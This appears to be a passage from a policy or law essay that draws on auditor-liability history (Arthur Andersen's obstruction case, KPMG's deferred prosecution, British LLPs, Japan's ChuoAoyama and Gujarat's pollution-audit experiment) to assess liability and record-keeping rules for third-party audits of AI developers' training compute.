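The other obstacle is proof. The trial judge in *Simon* said he would have taken a more lenient view of the evidence than the jury did, and the judge in *Natelli* called Scansaroli's guilt a close question. Prosecutors might have little more than one person's memory of a conversation to use against the auditor who ignored the engineer. The auditor who worked out the true total would probably have left the calculation in its files. If it deleted the calculation to hide it from a federal regulator, it would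 commit another crime, which might be easier to prove.

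## The prosecution of Arthur Andersen

The US government's best-known case against an audit firm was about destroyed records, not a false certificate. In June 2002 a jury convicted Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, of obstructing an investigation into its client Enron. Andersen stopped auditing public companies within three months. By the time the Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 2005, almost nothing of the firm remained.

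### Waste Management and earlier trouble

In June 2001 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had already found that Andersen issued false audit reports on Waste Management, a rubbish-collection company, for 1993 to 1996. The company had by then admitted overstating its pre-tax profits by $1.43 billion.

Andersen's staff had spotted many of the errors at the time, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Arthur Andersen LLP* (2001). In the 1993 audit they calculated errors of $128 million, enough to cut that year's profit before special items by 12%. Waste Management refused to correct them. Andersen's senior partners approved the accounts anyway, and the company's executives signed a plan to write off the errors, typically over five to seven years. A year later the company was still using the same accounting practices. Waste Management was also a valuable client, and between 1991 and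 1997 Andersen billed its headquarters $7.5 million for audits and $11.8 million for other work.

A developer could offer a compute auditor the same bargain, promising to count reinforcement learning compute next year if the auditor accepts this year's figure without it. An auditor that agreed would knowingly certify a false figure.

Andersen settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid $7 million, then the largest civil penalty against a Big Five accounting firm, according to CNNfn's *Andersen wrong on audits* (2001). A court also ordered it not to break securities law again. *Andersen's Fall from Grace* (Brickey, 2003) describes an even closer precedent. In 1996, Andersen paid $10.3 million to settle federal fraud charges over Colonial Realty, a Connecticut property company, and prosecutors agreed not to take the firm to trial. In that case too, Andersen had begun destroying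 "extraneous" files when the client's troubles emerged.

### The shredding

Andersen audited Enron, an energy company, and also sold it internal auditing and consulting services. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Brickey notes that more than 85 Andersen accountants had left to work for Enron since 1989. When one of Andersen's technical experts objected to Enron's accounting, Enron complained and Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

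Andersen's team let Enron combine the results of several off-balance-sheet entities, called Raptors, so that the group appeared profitable. Andersen's own experts called this a "black-and-white" violation of accounting rules, according to the Supreme Court's opinion in *Arthur Andersen LLP v. United States* (2005). The opinion is also the main source for the events of autumn 2001.

| Date in 2001 | Event |
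|---|---|
| 9 October | Nancy Temple, a lawyer at Andersen, noted that an SEC investigation was "highly probable". |
| 10 October | Michael Odom, a partner, urged 89 employees to follow the firm's document policy. If they destroyed papers under it and a lawsuit came the next day, he said, "whatever there was that might have been of interest to somebody is gone". |
| 16 October | Enron announced its quarterly results, including a $1.01 billion charge against earnings. |
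| 19 October | Enron forwarded to Andersen a letter in which the SEC said it had opened an investigation. |
| 23 October | David Duncan, who led the Enron audit, told his team to comply with the policy. Large-scale shredding followed. |
| 31 October | Duncan began destroying a paper marked "smoking gun" in front of one of Andersen's own forensic investigators, who warned him to keep documents. |
| 8 November | The SEC served Andersen with a subpoena for its records. |
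| 9 November | Duncan's secretary emailed staff: "No more shredding". |

Andersen's document retention policy required staff to keep only information that supported the audit, but to destroy nothing relevant once someone had threatened litigation. A reminder to follow the policy could therefore mean either discarding files or preserving them, and Andersen's managers did not say which they meant.

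It is still unclear how much evidence the shredding destroyed. The Department of Justice's *News Conference* (2002) said that "literally tons" of paper were destroyed and that offices in Chicago, Portland and London had taken part. Morrison (2004), a retired accountant who began her career at Andersen, replied that staff had destroyed duplicates of old memos, old magazines and requests for charitable donations. Nobody can now check what the papers contained, which is a good reason for the law to punish the destruction itself without requiring proof of their contents.

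### Indictment, trial and sentence

Andersen reported the shredding to the authorities on 4 January 2002 and announced it publicly six days later. It then tried to negotiate a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors postpone a criminal case and drop it if the firm keeps its promises. According to Brickey, the talks failed mainly because Andersen refused to admit wrongdoing as a firm and the two sides disagreed about how long the agreement should last. Andersen also feared that states would revoke its licences.

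Andersen turned down deferred prosecution both before and after the indictment, according to Samuel Buell, who discloses that he was a lead trial lawyer for the prosecution. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Arthur Andersen Corporate Criminal Liability and the Rise of Deferred and Non* reports his account. Andersen's own trial lawyer later said it would have accepted, "in a New York second", the deal that the bank Merrill Lynch got. But Brickey points out that Merrill Lynch had to accept responsibility for its employees' acts, which Andersen had refused to do.

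A grand jury indicted Andersen on 7 March, and the Justice Department announced the charge a week later, according to ABC News' *Arthur Andersen Indicted in Enron Case*. The single count alleged that the firm had corruptly persuaded its employees to withhold or alter documents needed in official proceedings. It did not allege that Andersen had knowingly certified false accounts, so prosecutors did not have to prove what the partners understood about Enron's finances. The maximum penalty was a $500,000 fine and five years' probation. When a reporter asked whether the charge amounted to a death penalty, Deputy Attorney General Larry Thompson said he had weighed the usual factors, and later added that nobody should be able to claim to be "too big or too important" to indict.

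Duncan pleaded guilty in April and testified against the firm. The jury deliberated for seven days and reported that it was deadlocked. The judge told it to keep trying, and three days later, on 15 June, it convicted Andersen. Jurors told reporters that an email from Temple to Duncan about a note for the files, rather than the shredding, had decided the case for them. Andersen had doubted Enron's description of the $1.01 billion charge as "non-recurring", and Temple suggested deleting words that might imply Andersen thought Enron's press release was misleading.

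In October the judge imposed a $500,000 fine and five years' probation, as Ainslie, in *Indicting corporations revisited*, records.

### What the Supreme Court found wrong

The statute made it a crime to "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade another person to withhold or destroy documents, with the aim of keeping them out of an official proceeding. On 31 May 2005 all nine justices agreed that the trial judge had misdescribed this crime to the jury. Chief Justice William Rehnquist identified these errors:

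- **Knowledge of wrongdoing.** The judge said jurors could convict even if Andersen "honestly and sincerely believed that its conduct was lawful". Rehnquist held that only someone conscious of doing wrong can "knowingly" and "corruptly" persuade.
- **The meaning of "corruptly".** The standard instruction required dishonesty and an intent to "subvert or undermine" a proceeding. At the prosecutors' request, the judge left out dishonesty and added "impede". But anyone who innocently persuades another person to withhold information impedes the government to some extent, so the definition no longer separated guilty conduct from innocent conduct.
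- **A link to a proceeding.** The judge let jurors convict without connecting the shredding to any particular proceeding. The statute did not require a proceeding to have begun, but Rehnquist held that the persuader must at least have had one in mind.

Rehnquist stressed that persuading people to withhold information is often lawful. A mother, for example, may tell her son to use his right to silence. Companies adopt document retention policies partly to keep information from outsiders, including the government, and a manager may ordinarily tell staff to follow them.

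The Court sent the case back rather than acquitting Andersen, and a properly instructed jury could have considered Temple's note of 9 October and Duncan's behaviour with the "smoking gun" paper. The government dropped the charge that November, and a judge let Duncan withdraw his guilty plea. The quality of the audits was never at issue, so the ruling did not vindicate them. The SEC claimed that Duncan had been reckless in approving Enron's accounts, and in 2008 he settled without admitting the claim.

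### What destroyed the firm

The fine was trivial for a firm with American revenue of $4 billion a year. The conviction mattered because an SEC rule bars accountants convicted of a felony from practising before the SEC, which includes auditing public companies. CFO reported that Andersen acknowledged a judgment of conviction would be grounds for automatic suspension. On the day of the verdict, the SEC (2002) announced that Andersen would stop practising before it by 31 August. The firm also gave up its licences in all 50 states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Andersen Says Goodbye to Accounting*.

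But many clients and most of the staff had left before the verdict. The next table combines figures from Brickey, Accountancy Age's *One-in-ten audit clients have left Andersen*, the Los Angeles Times' *Company Fading From Big 5 Picture* and the Southeast Missourian.

| Time | Public-company clients | Staff in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 2,300 | 26,000–28,000 |
| Soon after the indictment | 2,052 | Not reported |
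| Verdict, June 2002 | About 1,500–1,600 | About 10,000 |
| End of August 2002 | None | Under 3,000 |

Clients began leaving in January, when Andersen disclosed the shredding, but the early losses were small. Barton (2005), in *Who Cares about Auditor Reputation?*, found that about 95% of the companies in his sample stayed through Enron's bankruptcy and the news of the shredding, and changed auditors only after the indictment. By the verdict, Andersen had lost about a third of all its clients and more than 60% of its staff.

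Some evidence suggests that the damage began before the indictment. An article in Mises Daily compared the share prices of 20 companies that Andersen audited with those of 20 similar companies, and found that Andersen's clients had already fallen about 6% behind by then. The sample is very small, however, and investors may already have been expecting charges. Andersen also faced huge lawsuits over Enron. According to a newspaper report that Brickey cites, Deloitte and Ernst & Young ended merger talks with Andersen around the time of the indictment because of concerns about liability.

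The lawsuits might have bankrupted Andersen eventually, but the indictment best explains why it collapsed so quickly. A company choosing an auditor in spring 2002 needed one that could still sign its accounts the following year. The risk that Andersen would be convicted and then banned was a good reason to leave. The ban therefore did much of its damage before it took effect, and the Supreme Court could not undo that damage.

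### The case against indicting firms

Most of Andersen's employees had nothing to do with Enron, and nearly all of them lost their jobs at the firm. People harmed by its audits also lost a defendant that could pay. Enron's shareholders recovered more than $7 billion in settlements, mostly from banks, but only $72.5 million from Andersen's American firm.

In 2005 the Justice Department charged KPMG, another of the largest accounting firms, with conspiracy but, unlike in the Andersen case, deferred the prosecution until the end of 2006. KPMG had sold wealthy clients tax shelters that generated at least $11 billion in false losses and cost the government at least $2.5 billion in tax, according to the IRS's *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). The firm admitted that it had committed fraud and that its staff had hidden the shelters from the tax authorities. In return for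 the deferral, KPMG paid $456 million, closed two parts of its tax practice and accepted an outside monitor for three years.

Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy (*Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference*, 2005). According to Rediff (2005), government lawyers wanted to avoid repeating the job losses at Andersen.

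The deferred prosecution protected KPMG's innocent employees, and the government dropped the charge after the firm complied with the agreement. But prosecutors' pressure on KPMG defeated most of their own case against its former staff. They had pressed the firm to stop paying these people's legal fees, and it did so because it feared indictment. In 2007 a judge dismissed the charges against 13 of them because this pressure had violated their right to a lawyer, and an appeals court agreed.

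### Do convictions really kill companies?

Markoff (2012), in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, tested the fear that convictions destroy companies by examining publicly traded companies convicted between 2001 and 2010. He found that none had failed because of its conviction. Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* gives the figures from a draft of the study. Of 51 companies, 36 were still trading much as before, and 11 had merged or been taken over on favourable terms. Four had failed, but Markoff did not think the failures were connected to the convictions. He concluded that prosecutors should seek more convictions and defer fewer cases.

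The study is weaker evidence that an auditor would survive a conviction. Prosecutors may have avoided convicting the companies most likely to collapse, in which case the 51 convicted companies were unusually likely to survive. Andersen was also a partnership, and the study covered only listed companies. Markoff would still allow deferred prosecution if a conviction threatened a company's core business. Although a convicted chemical company can usually keep selling chemicals, an auditor loses most of its business if it can no longer sign audits.

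Buell argues instead that the case does not show prosecutors should never indict a firm, because Andersen could probably have survived by admitting what its employees had done. His argument is persuasive, though he was one of the lawyers who tried the case. It also depends on what the firm's regulators would have done, and the SEC had given no assurance that it would waive its ban if Andersen pleaded guilty.

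The collapse also made the next prosecution harder. *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the four remaining large firms audited more than 78% of American public companies, or 99% when measured by sales. It also found that only 13% of Andersen's former clients had moved to smaller firms. If prosecutors had destroyed KPMG as well, some multinationals would have had almost no independent auditors to choose from, because auditors may not audit companies they do certain kinds of consulting for.

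Hamdani and Klement (2008), in *Corporate Crime and Deterrence*, note the common view that the threat of going out of business gives firms a powerful incentive to prevent crime. That incentive disappears if the partners of a large audit firm believe that no prosecutor would carry out the threat. Thompson said in 2002 that no firm should be too important to indict, but the treatment of KPMG in 2005 suggested that a few firms had become too important.

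The dilemma comes largely from tying the ban to the conviction. A regulator could instead suspend the guilty partners, appoint a monitor and let everyone else keep working. Prosecutors could then convict a firm without automatically closing it.

### Record-keeping after Enron

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, six weeks after the verdict. The old law punished people who persuaded others to destroy documents, so an auditor that shredded its own papers might have escaped liability. The Act added 18 USC 1512(c), which covers anyone who corruptly destroys a record to keep it out of an official proceeding and carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. It also created the records offence in section 1519, which covers both destroying and falsifying records. Prosecutors therefore no longer needed the old law for a case like Andersen's by the time the Supreme Court interpreted it.

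Section 1519 covers records, documents and "tangible objects", but the Supreme Court has read the last phrase narrowly. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), it threw out a fisherman's conviction under the section for getting rid of undersized fish before inspectors could measure them again. The Court read "tangible objects" as meaning objects that record or preserve information, which would include a server holding job logs.

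The Act also made it a crime for accountants who audit public companies to knowingly and wilfully fail to keep their working papers for five years. An SEC rule lengthened the period to seven years and requires auditors to keep significant material that contradicts their final conclusion. The audit regulator's standards require auditors to complete the file within 14 days of the report's release, after which they may add documents but not remove them. Andersen's policy of keeping only what supported the audit would now break these rules.

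### A compute auditor's working papers

The retention rules apply to audits of public companies' accounts, so they do not cover a compute certificate. Section 1519 applies to everyone, but it only forbids destroying records to obstruct an investigation. It does not specify which records an auditor must keep when nobody expects one.

Developers will often want an auditor to keep as little as possible, because job logs can reveal how they train unreleased models. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on the developer's premises. Suppose the contract in the running example requires the auditor to delete its copies of the logs 30 days after it signs the certificate. The auditor may ordinarily delete them, for the reason Rehnquist gave about document policies. But if a whistleblower reveals the missing 75 days on day 20, the auditor should suspend the deletion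 without waiting for a subpoena. If it deletes the logs on day 21 to keep them from a federal regulator, it commits a crime even if its certificate was an honest mistake.

Prosecutors would still have to prove that purpose, and an auditor might say it was only following the contract. An internal email that, like Temple's note, called an investigation "highly probable" would badly weaken that defence. The parties could avoid this problem by stating in the contract that deletion stops as soon as either side expects an investigation or a lawsuit.

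Deleting text from drafts is also risky. If a junior auditor writes "total may exceed 10^26" and a partner deletes the line before signing, a jury may later mistake an honest correction for a cover-up. It is safer to leave the note in the file and add the reason for rejecting it.

An honest auditor also has reason to keep evidence. If the developer deceived it with relabelled logs, it would need those logs to show a court what it had seen. If the developer won't let copies leave the building, the auditor could record a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer or a neutral custodian could then store the logs, and a court could later use the hashes to check that they were the ones the auditor had read. The custodian is the better choice, because the developer could destroy a log and it could not be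 recovered from its hash.

### A small field of auditors

A specialist compute auditor might have 30 staff, so charging it would harm few innocent employees, and the partner who signed the false certificate might well run the firm. The concern for bystanders that saved KPMG would carry less weight. But the firm's clients might find it harder to replace their auditor than Andersen's clients did, since four other large firms already knew how to audit accounts.

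The federal FRONTIER bill could recreate the conditions that made Andersen's conviction fatal to the firm, because it would require the largest developers to use a licensed IVO and require the Commerce Department to revoke the licence of any IVO that failed to meet its obligations. If only three firms had licences and one partner at one of them lied, the department would have to close that firm's IVO business or avoid finding a violation. Officials who feared leaving developers without a verifier would be tempted to avoid the finding. The bill could reduce that temptation by letting the department bar the partner, install a monitor and postpone revocation until the firm's clients had found a replacement.

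A change of auditor can also expose old frauds. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) studied the extra scrutiny that Andersen's former clients faced after it collapsed. From the existing frauds that came to light, they estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are normally detected. A compute regulator could get the same benefit without a firm collapsing if it made developers change auditors every few years, so that a new auditor would check what the chips were doing after day 100. This would work only if several firms could do the audit.

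## Whether liability makes auditors more careful

Even if lawsuits rarely compensate victims in full, the threat of one might prevent false certificates. This argument from deterrence has four premises:

- Auditors work differently when the expected cost of a false certificate changes.
- Somebody eventually discovers that a false certificate is false.
- The auditor then actually pays.
- A careful audit lets fewer false figures through than a careless one.

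### What carelessness costs

Suppose the auditor in the running example can earn its $2 million fee in two ways. A careful audit costs it $1.2 million, and it ends up signing a false figure 2% of the time. A careless audit costs $0.4 million, and it signs a false figure 10% of the time. Half of these false certificates later come to light, and the auditor pays a sum L for each one that does. The numbers are invented, but they show how the premises fit together. In millions of dollars, the average profit on an audit is:

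careful: 2 − 1.2 − (2% × 50% × L) = 0.8 − 0.01L

careless: 2 − 0.4 − (10% × 50% × L) = 1.6 − 0.05L

An auditor earns the same on average whether it is careful or careless when L is $20 million. If it expects to pay less than that, it earns more by being careless. Above $80 million, even a careful auditor loses money on average.

These formulas assume strict liability, under which the auditor pays for every false certificate that is discovered, even if the auditor was careful. Courts usually hold auditors liable only for negligence. If courts applied that rule without error, the careful auditor would pay nothing for the false figures it missed and would keep its $0.8 million.

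| Sum payable (L) | Careless auditor's profit | Careful auditor's profit, strict liability | Careful auditor's profit, perfect negligence rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $1.1 million | $0.7 million | $0.8 million |
| $20 million | $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $0.8 million |
| $50 million | −$0.9 million | $0.3 million | $0.8 million |
| $80 million | −$2.4 million | 0 | $0.8 million |
| $200 million | −$8.4 million | −$1.2 million | $0.8 million |

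If courts applied a negligence rule without error, careful work would be more profitable than careless work once L exceeded $16 million, and no award would make careful work unprofitable. But courts make mistakes, especially when a profession has no settled standards. If they wrongly blamed the careful auditor in a quarter of the cases that came to light, that auditor would lose money once L exceeded $320 million. The risk to careful auditors therefore depends as much on how often courts wrongly blame them as on how much courts award.

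The calculation also leaves out the client's reaction. The careful auditor catches a false figure in eight more audits out of every hundred, and a developer may respond by hiring another auditor. If each of those discoveries costs the auditor $5 million in future profit, care is profitable under strict liability only if L exceeds $30 million.

### Auditors who cannot pay

A specialist firm worth $10 million cannot lose more than $10 million. It earns $1.1 million from a careless audit and $0.7 million from a careful one, whether the claim is for $20 million or $2 billion. Even under a perfect negligence rule, it earns $0.3 million more by being careless.

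Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because it has too little money or insurance to pay the damages a court could award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this affects care. Society's total cost is x + p(x)ℓ, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and ℓ is the loss if one happens. The best level of care minimizes this total. In the example, a careful audit is worth its extra $0.8 million once a false certificate does more than $10 million of harm. But a firm compares the cost of care with what it could lose. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000.

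Shavell found that under strict liability, the poorest firms take no care, and above that level care increases with wealth. Under negligence, a firm switches to full care at a lower level of wealth ($16 million instead of $20 million in the example), because doing so frees it from liability. MacMinn (2002), in *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that strict liability can work better than negligence if care costs money, as an auditor's staff hours do. With the numbers used here, negligence still works better.

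Judgment-proof firms also have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. A law can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell showed that the effect on care depends on whether the insurer can observe how careful a firm is. An insurer that can will charge careless firms more, but otherwise a fully insured firm would lose nothing by being held liable and may take less care than it did without insurance. A compute auditor's insurer could easily check whether the auditor had obtained the job logs for the whole period, but would find it harder to tell whether anyone had read them properly.

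A law could instead require auditors to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warned that such rules may keep out firms that should be in the market. If a false certificate typically costs $200 million, a careful auditor's average liability under strict liability may be only $2 million per audit. Requiring auditors to hold $200 million would exclude almost every specialist.

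The problem is less serious for large firms. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, list possible reviewers of AI developers, from the Big Four accounting firms to small evaluators such as METR. They also suggest that a Big Four firm and an evaluator could work together. Shavell suggested extending liability to anyone who has assets and can control the person likely to cause harm, which in such a partnership would mean making the large firm liable for the small one's mistakes.

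In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan distinguish wrongdoers who cannot pay from those who are never caught. A legislature can make up for a low chance of discovery by raising damages, but this has no effect on a firm that already stands to lose everything it owns.

### Gatekeepers

The law professor Reinier Kraakman argued in 1986 that the law can sometimes prevent wrongdoing by penalising people who could have blocked it by refusing to cooperate. He called them gatekeepers. Auditors are a standard example, because a company can't normally sell shares to the public without audited accounts. Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability worthwhile only if:

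- ordinary penalties do not deter the wrongdoer;
- the gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene;
- the gatekeeper can stop the wrongdoing whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has;
- the law can get the gatekeeper to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Compute auditing easily meets the first condition, because a $1 million penalty is unlikely to deter a developer with $500 million in revenue. But while certificates are voluntary, an auditor can do little to stop a developer by refusing to issue one.

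Other scholars have debated how much a gatekeeper should pay. Frank Partnoy proposed in 2001 that gatekeepers should be strictly liable for an agreed share of what their client owes for securities fraud, with a minimum share set by law. John Coffee proposed in 2004 making the gatekeeper something like an insurer, but capping its payment at a multiple of the highest yearly revenue it had recently earned from the client. Either plan could make careful work more profitable than careless work while keeping the audit worth doing. A 15% share of a $200 million loss is $30 million, and so is a cap of fifteen times the $2 million fee. With liability of $30 million, the careful auditor earns $0.5 million and the careless one $0.1 million.

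Neither plan needs a judge to decide what a competent compute auditor would have done, which is an advantage while there is no agreed standard. But an auditor deceived by expertly forged logs would pay as much as one that never looked at any logs.

In 2003, Assaf Hamdani pointed out another drawback of holding gatekeepers such as auditors liable. A gatekeeper that cannot tell honest clients from dishonest ones has to charge both for the risk. Honest clients may then decide that the service is not worth the price, while dishonest clients gain more from it and stay. Fees rise again because the remaining clients are riskier. Voluntary compute certificates are vulnerable to this problem because an honest developer can stop buying them.

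### British firms that limited their liability

If the threat of liability makes auditors more careful, reducing it should make them less careful. Britain created a test of this in 2001, when it first allowed audit firms to become limited liability partnerships (LLPs). In an ordinary partnership, all the partners can lose their homes and savings because of one partner's negligence. An LLP protects the other partners' personal wealth, but the firm's money and the negligent partner's personal wealth are still at risk.

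Lennox and Li (2012), in *The consequences of protecting audit partners’ personal assets*, studied 392,987 audits by 95 audit firms from 1999 to 2008. Of these firms, 38 became LLPs and 57 did not. Lennox and Li compared each switching firm's audits before and after the change, and used the other 57 firms to account for trends that affected all firms.

They found no significant change in how often auditors qualified their opinions or added warnings. Clients' abnormal accruals, which are accounting adjustments not explained by a company's operations and can indicate manipulated profits, did not change significantly either. Nor did fees and market shares, so clients apparently did not think audits had become worse. The main difference was that the share of fees from publicly traded companies, which are more likely to lead to lawsuits, rose by 2.7 percentage points.

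This is good evidence that firms can protect innocent partners without harming audits. It is much weaker evidence that liability makes no difference, because the partner who did careless work could still lose everything. Lennox and Li point out that the change gave partners less reason to check one another's work but more reason to be careful with their own, since that care now protected their personal wealth. These opposite effects may have cancelled out. The firms also chose whether to switch, and the method corrects only for differences between firms that stayed the same over time.

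Chinese studies look more directly at auditors' personal liability for negligence. Lennox and Li cite research finding that, in audits from 2000 to 2004, unlimited partnerships issued critical opinions more often than limited companies, whose owners were protected even if they were negligent. From 2010 China made audit firms give up the company form, which removed the limit on what a negligent auditor could lose. He, Pan and Tian found in *Legal Liability, Government Intervention, and Auditor Behaviour* that auditors then became more likely to issue modified opinions, which contain a reservation or warning.

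The threat of personal liability also depends on someone enforcing it. Liquidators in Hong Kong rarely name individual partners when they sue an audit firm, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

### Differences among American states

*State Liability Regimes within the United States and Auditor Reporting* (Anantharaman, Pittman and Wans, 2016) compared states with different rules on outsiders' claims and shared liability. It found that auditors in states with heavy liability more often gave financially distressed clients a going-concern warning, which says that the client may not survive the coming year.

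That pattern could have other causes, such as differences between the companies in each state. Anantharaman and colleagues therefore looked at two sudden cuts in liability, California's 1992 *Bily* judgment and New Jersey's 1995 statute. After each change, auditors gave fewer warnings to clients in that state than to similar clients elsewhere. This is the most direct evidence that auditors respond to the rules on who may sue them.

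Gaver, Paterson and Pacini (2012), in *The influence of auditor state-level legal liability on conservative financial reporting*, report a similar effect in insurance. They studied 3,107 estimates of the money that private insurers operating in a single state needed for future claims. They expected auditors to insist on more cautious estimates where outsiders could sue more easily.

But more caution doesn't always make audits more accurate. An auditor can protect itself by warning about every doubtful client. *There's No Place Like Home* reports that smaller audit firms in states where such warnings were common were up to 6% more likely to issue one for the first time. These firms gave more false alarms and missed just as many failures. Local habit may explain that result better than liability does, but it shows that counting warnings is a poor way to measure audit quality. A compute auditor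 afraid of lawsuits might likewise certify every figure with a margin of error so wide that the certificate couldn't show whether the model was above or below a threshold.

A better measure is whether auditors warned about companies that really did fail. Research described in the Journal of Accountancy found that auditors became less likely to do so after Congress made securities suits harder to win in 1995. Lennox and Li note that studies of that law have no comparison group, because it applied to every firm at once. The large American audit firms had also become LLPs at about the same time. Barbara Su and her coauthors link a greater risk of lawsuits to better audits and easier borrowing for clients, according to Temple University's *What happens when auditors are sued?*

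A newer study, *Relative Liability Exposure for Negligence and Financial Reporting Quality* (Mayberry, Park and Zhang, 2024), suggests that the client's liability matters more than the auditor's. It used states' decisions to adopt or reject the audit interference rule, which limits an auditor's right to defend itself by blaming its client's negligence. Adopting the rule shifts liability from clients to auditors and rejecting it does the reverse, but the total stays the same.

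The study covered 2000 to 2015 and measured how often companies had to correct their published accounts. Corrections fell when states rejected the rule and clients became more exposed, but did not change significantly when states adopted it and auditors became more exposed. Clients with more to lose also paid higher audit fees, which suggests that they bought more thorough audits, according to Temple University's 2025 summary. Corrections are an imperfect measure because undetected errors are never corrected.

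The finding makes sense for compute because the developer knows about the 75 days and can easily include them, while the auditor has to find them. A developer that faced heavy damages for an understated figure would also have less reason to choose the cheapest audit, but only if it expected somebody to discover the error.

### Reputation without lawsuits in Japan

Auditors may be careful because they would lose clients after a scandal, even if nobody could sue them. In most countries, the effect of this threat is hard to separate from the effect of possible lawsuits. Investors in Japan hardly ever sued auditors in the 2000s, so Skinner and Srinivasan (2012), in *Audit Quality and Auditor Reputation*, could study the effect of reputation almost in isolation.

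ChuoAoyama, one of Japan's largest audit firms and an affiliate of PwC, had audited the cosmetics company Kanebo. In April 2005 Kanebo revealed that it had overstated its income by about 200 billion yen ($1.9 billion) over five years. Three of ChuoAoyama's auditors later admitted taking part in the fraud. In May 2006 Japan's financial regulator suspended the firm for two months, a punishment it had never imposed on so large an auditor.

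ChuoAoyama had 469 listed clients in the financial year before the suspension and 362 in the year after it, a fall of 23%. The 362 include 52 clients that moved to Aarata, a new firm that PwC had set up for higher-quality work. Other large audit firms typically lost about 1% of their clients in a year. Larger and faster-growing companies, which gain most from credible accounts, were the most likely to leave.

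Skinner and Srinivasan argue that these clients were not leaving a firm that was already collapsing. ChuoAoyama, renamed Misuzu, closed only in 2007, after accounting irregularities emerged at another client. The clients that left in 2006 also did not follow their old audit partners to new firms. Numata and Takeda (2010), in *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan*, found that the share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients fell on news of its poor audits.

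However, the suspension made leaving easier, because clients were supposed to find a temporary auditor anyway. Clients had also been slow to react before the regulator acted. Prosecutors indicted three of the firm's auditors in 2005, yet the firm had almost as many listed clients that year as the year before (471). ChuoAoyama seems to have suffered severely from a damaged reputation only after an official body announced that its work was bad.

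Reputation would also work differently for a compute auditor. Sony and Toyota wanted an auditor that investors trusted. A developer that wants to stay below a compute threshold may prefer an auditor that does not ask about reinforcement learning, so a reputation for leniency could attract clients.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and many were paying for leniency. An average audit cost about 24,000 rupees, well below the estimated cost of taking the required samples at most factories. Some auditors were evidently inventing their readings.

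Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 factories. They left about half under the old system. For the others, chosen at random, they made four changes:

- They assigned the auditor at random, so the factory could not choose it.
- They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work.
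- Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the engineers' earned more. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of the audits that were checked falsely reported pollution below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. The changes cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring better firms. The factories then reduced their pollution, and the dirtiest ones reduced it most.

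Like the factories, a developer near a compute threshold has a reason to want a figure just below it, and currently chooses and pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that stop AI developers from shopping for favourable auditors, and payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

The experiment did not change anyone's liability. Gujarat's rules already allowed the regulator to strike off an auditor that filed false reports, but the regulator gave audits little scrutiny before the experiment. Duflo and colleagues made four changes together, so they could not separate their effects, although they found signs that the accuracy bonus helped on its own. They also warn that the results may not apply to other industries. Compute is harder to check than smoke because an engineer can take a second sample from a chimney but cannot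 go back and observe last year's training run.

### Why discovery is the weakest premise for compute

The evidence reasonably supports the premise that auditors respond to incentives, but it is mixed on whether liability makes them more accurate. The other three premises are more doubtful for compute audits.

The auditor may pay little or nothing, because many of the people harmed have no claim and others will settle for a small part of what they claim. A $200 million claim with only a one in ten chance of succeeding has an expected cost of $20 million, which leaves the auditor indifferent between care and carelessness. If the auditor settles for 5% of the claim, roughly the share EY paid over NMC Health, the claim would have to be $400 million to have the same effect.

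Care may also achieve little against a determined developer. Suppose the developer forges logs so well that a careful auditor signs a false figure 8% of the time instead of 2%. Under strict liability, the auditor would then be better off being careful only if the liability exceeded $80 million, but a careful auditor would lose money above $20 million and a careless one above $32 million. No amount of liability would make careful work both profitable and better for the auditor than careless work. Heavier liability would raise fees or end the service without making anyone more careful.

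The threat of discovery is weaker still. Financial frauds often collapse on their own because a company that invented its cash eventually cannot pay its bills. A developer that leaves 75 days of training out of its report faces no such collapse, because its model still works well and customers have no reason to complain. Unless the developer rented its chips and a cloud company kept the billing records, discovery may depend on a whistleblower or a new auditor who reads the old logs.

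The next table shows how the chance of discovery changes the results under strict liability. The 33% row matches the share of corporate frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimate are normally detected.

| Share of false certificates discovered | Care pays if the auditor expects to pay more than | The careful auditor loses money above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $20 million | $80 million |
| 33% | $30 million | $120 million |
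| 10% | $100 million | $400 million |
| 5% | $200 million | $800 million |

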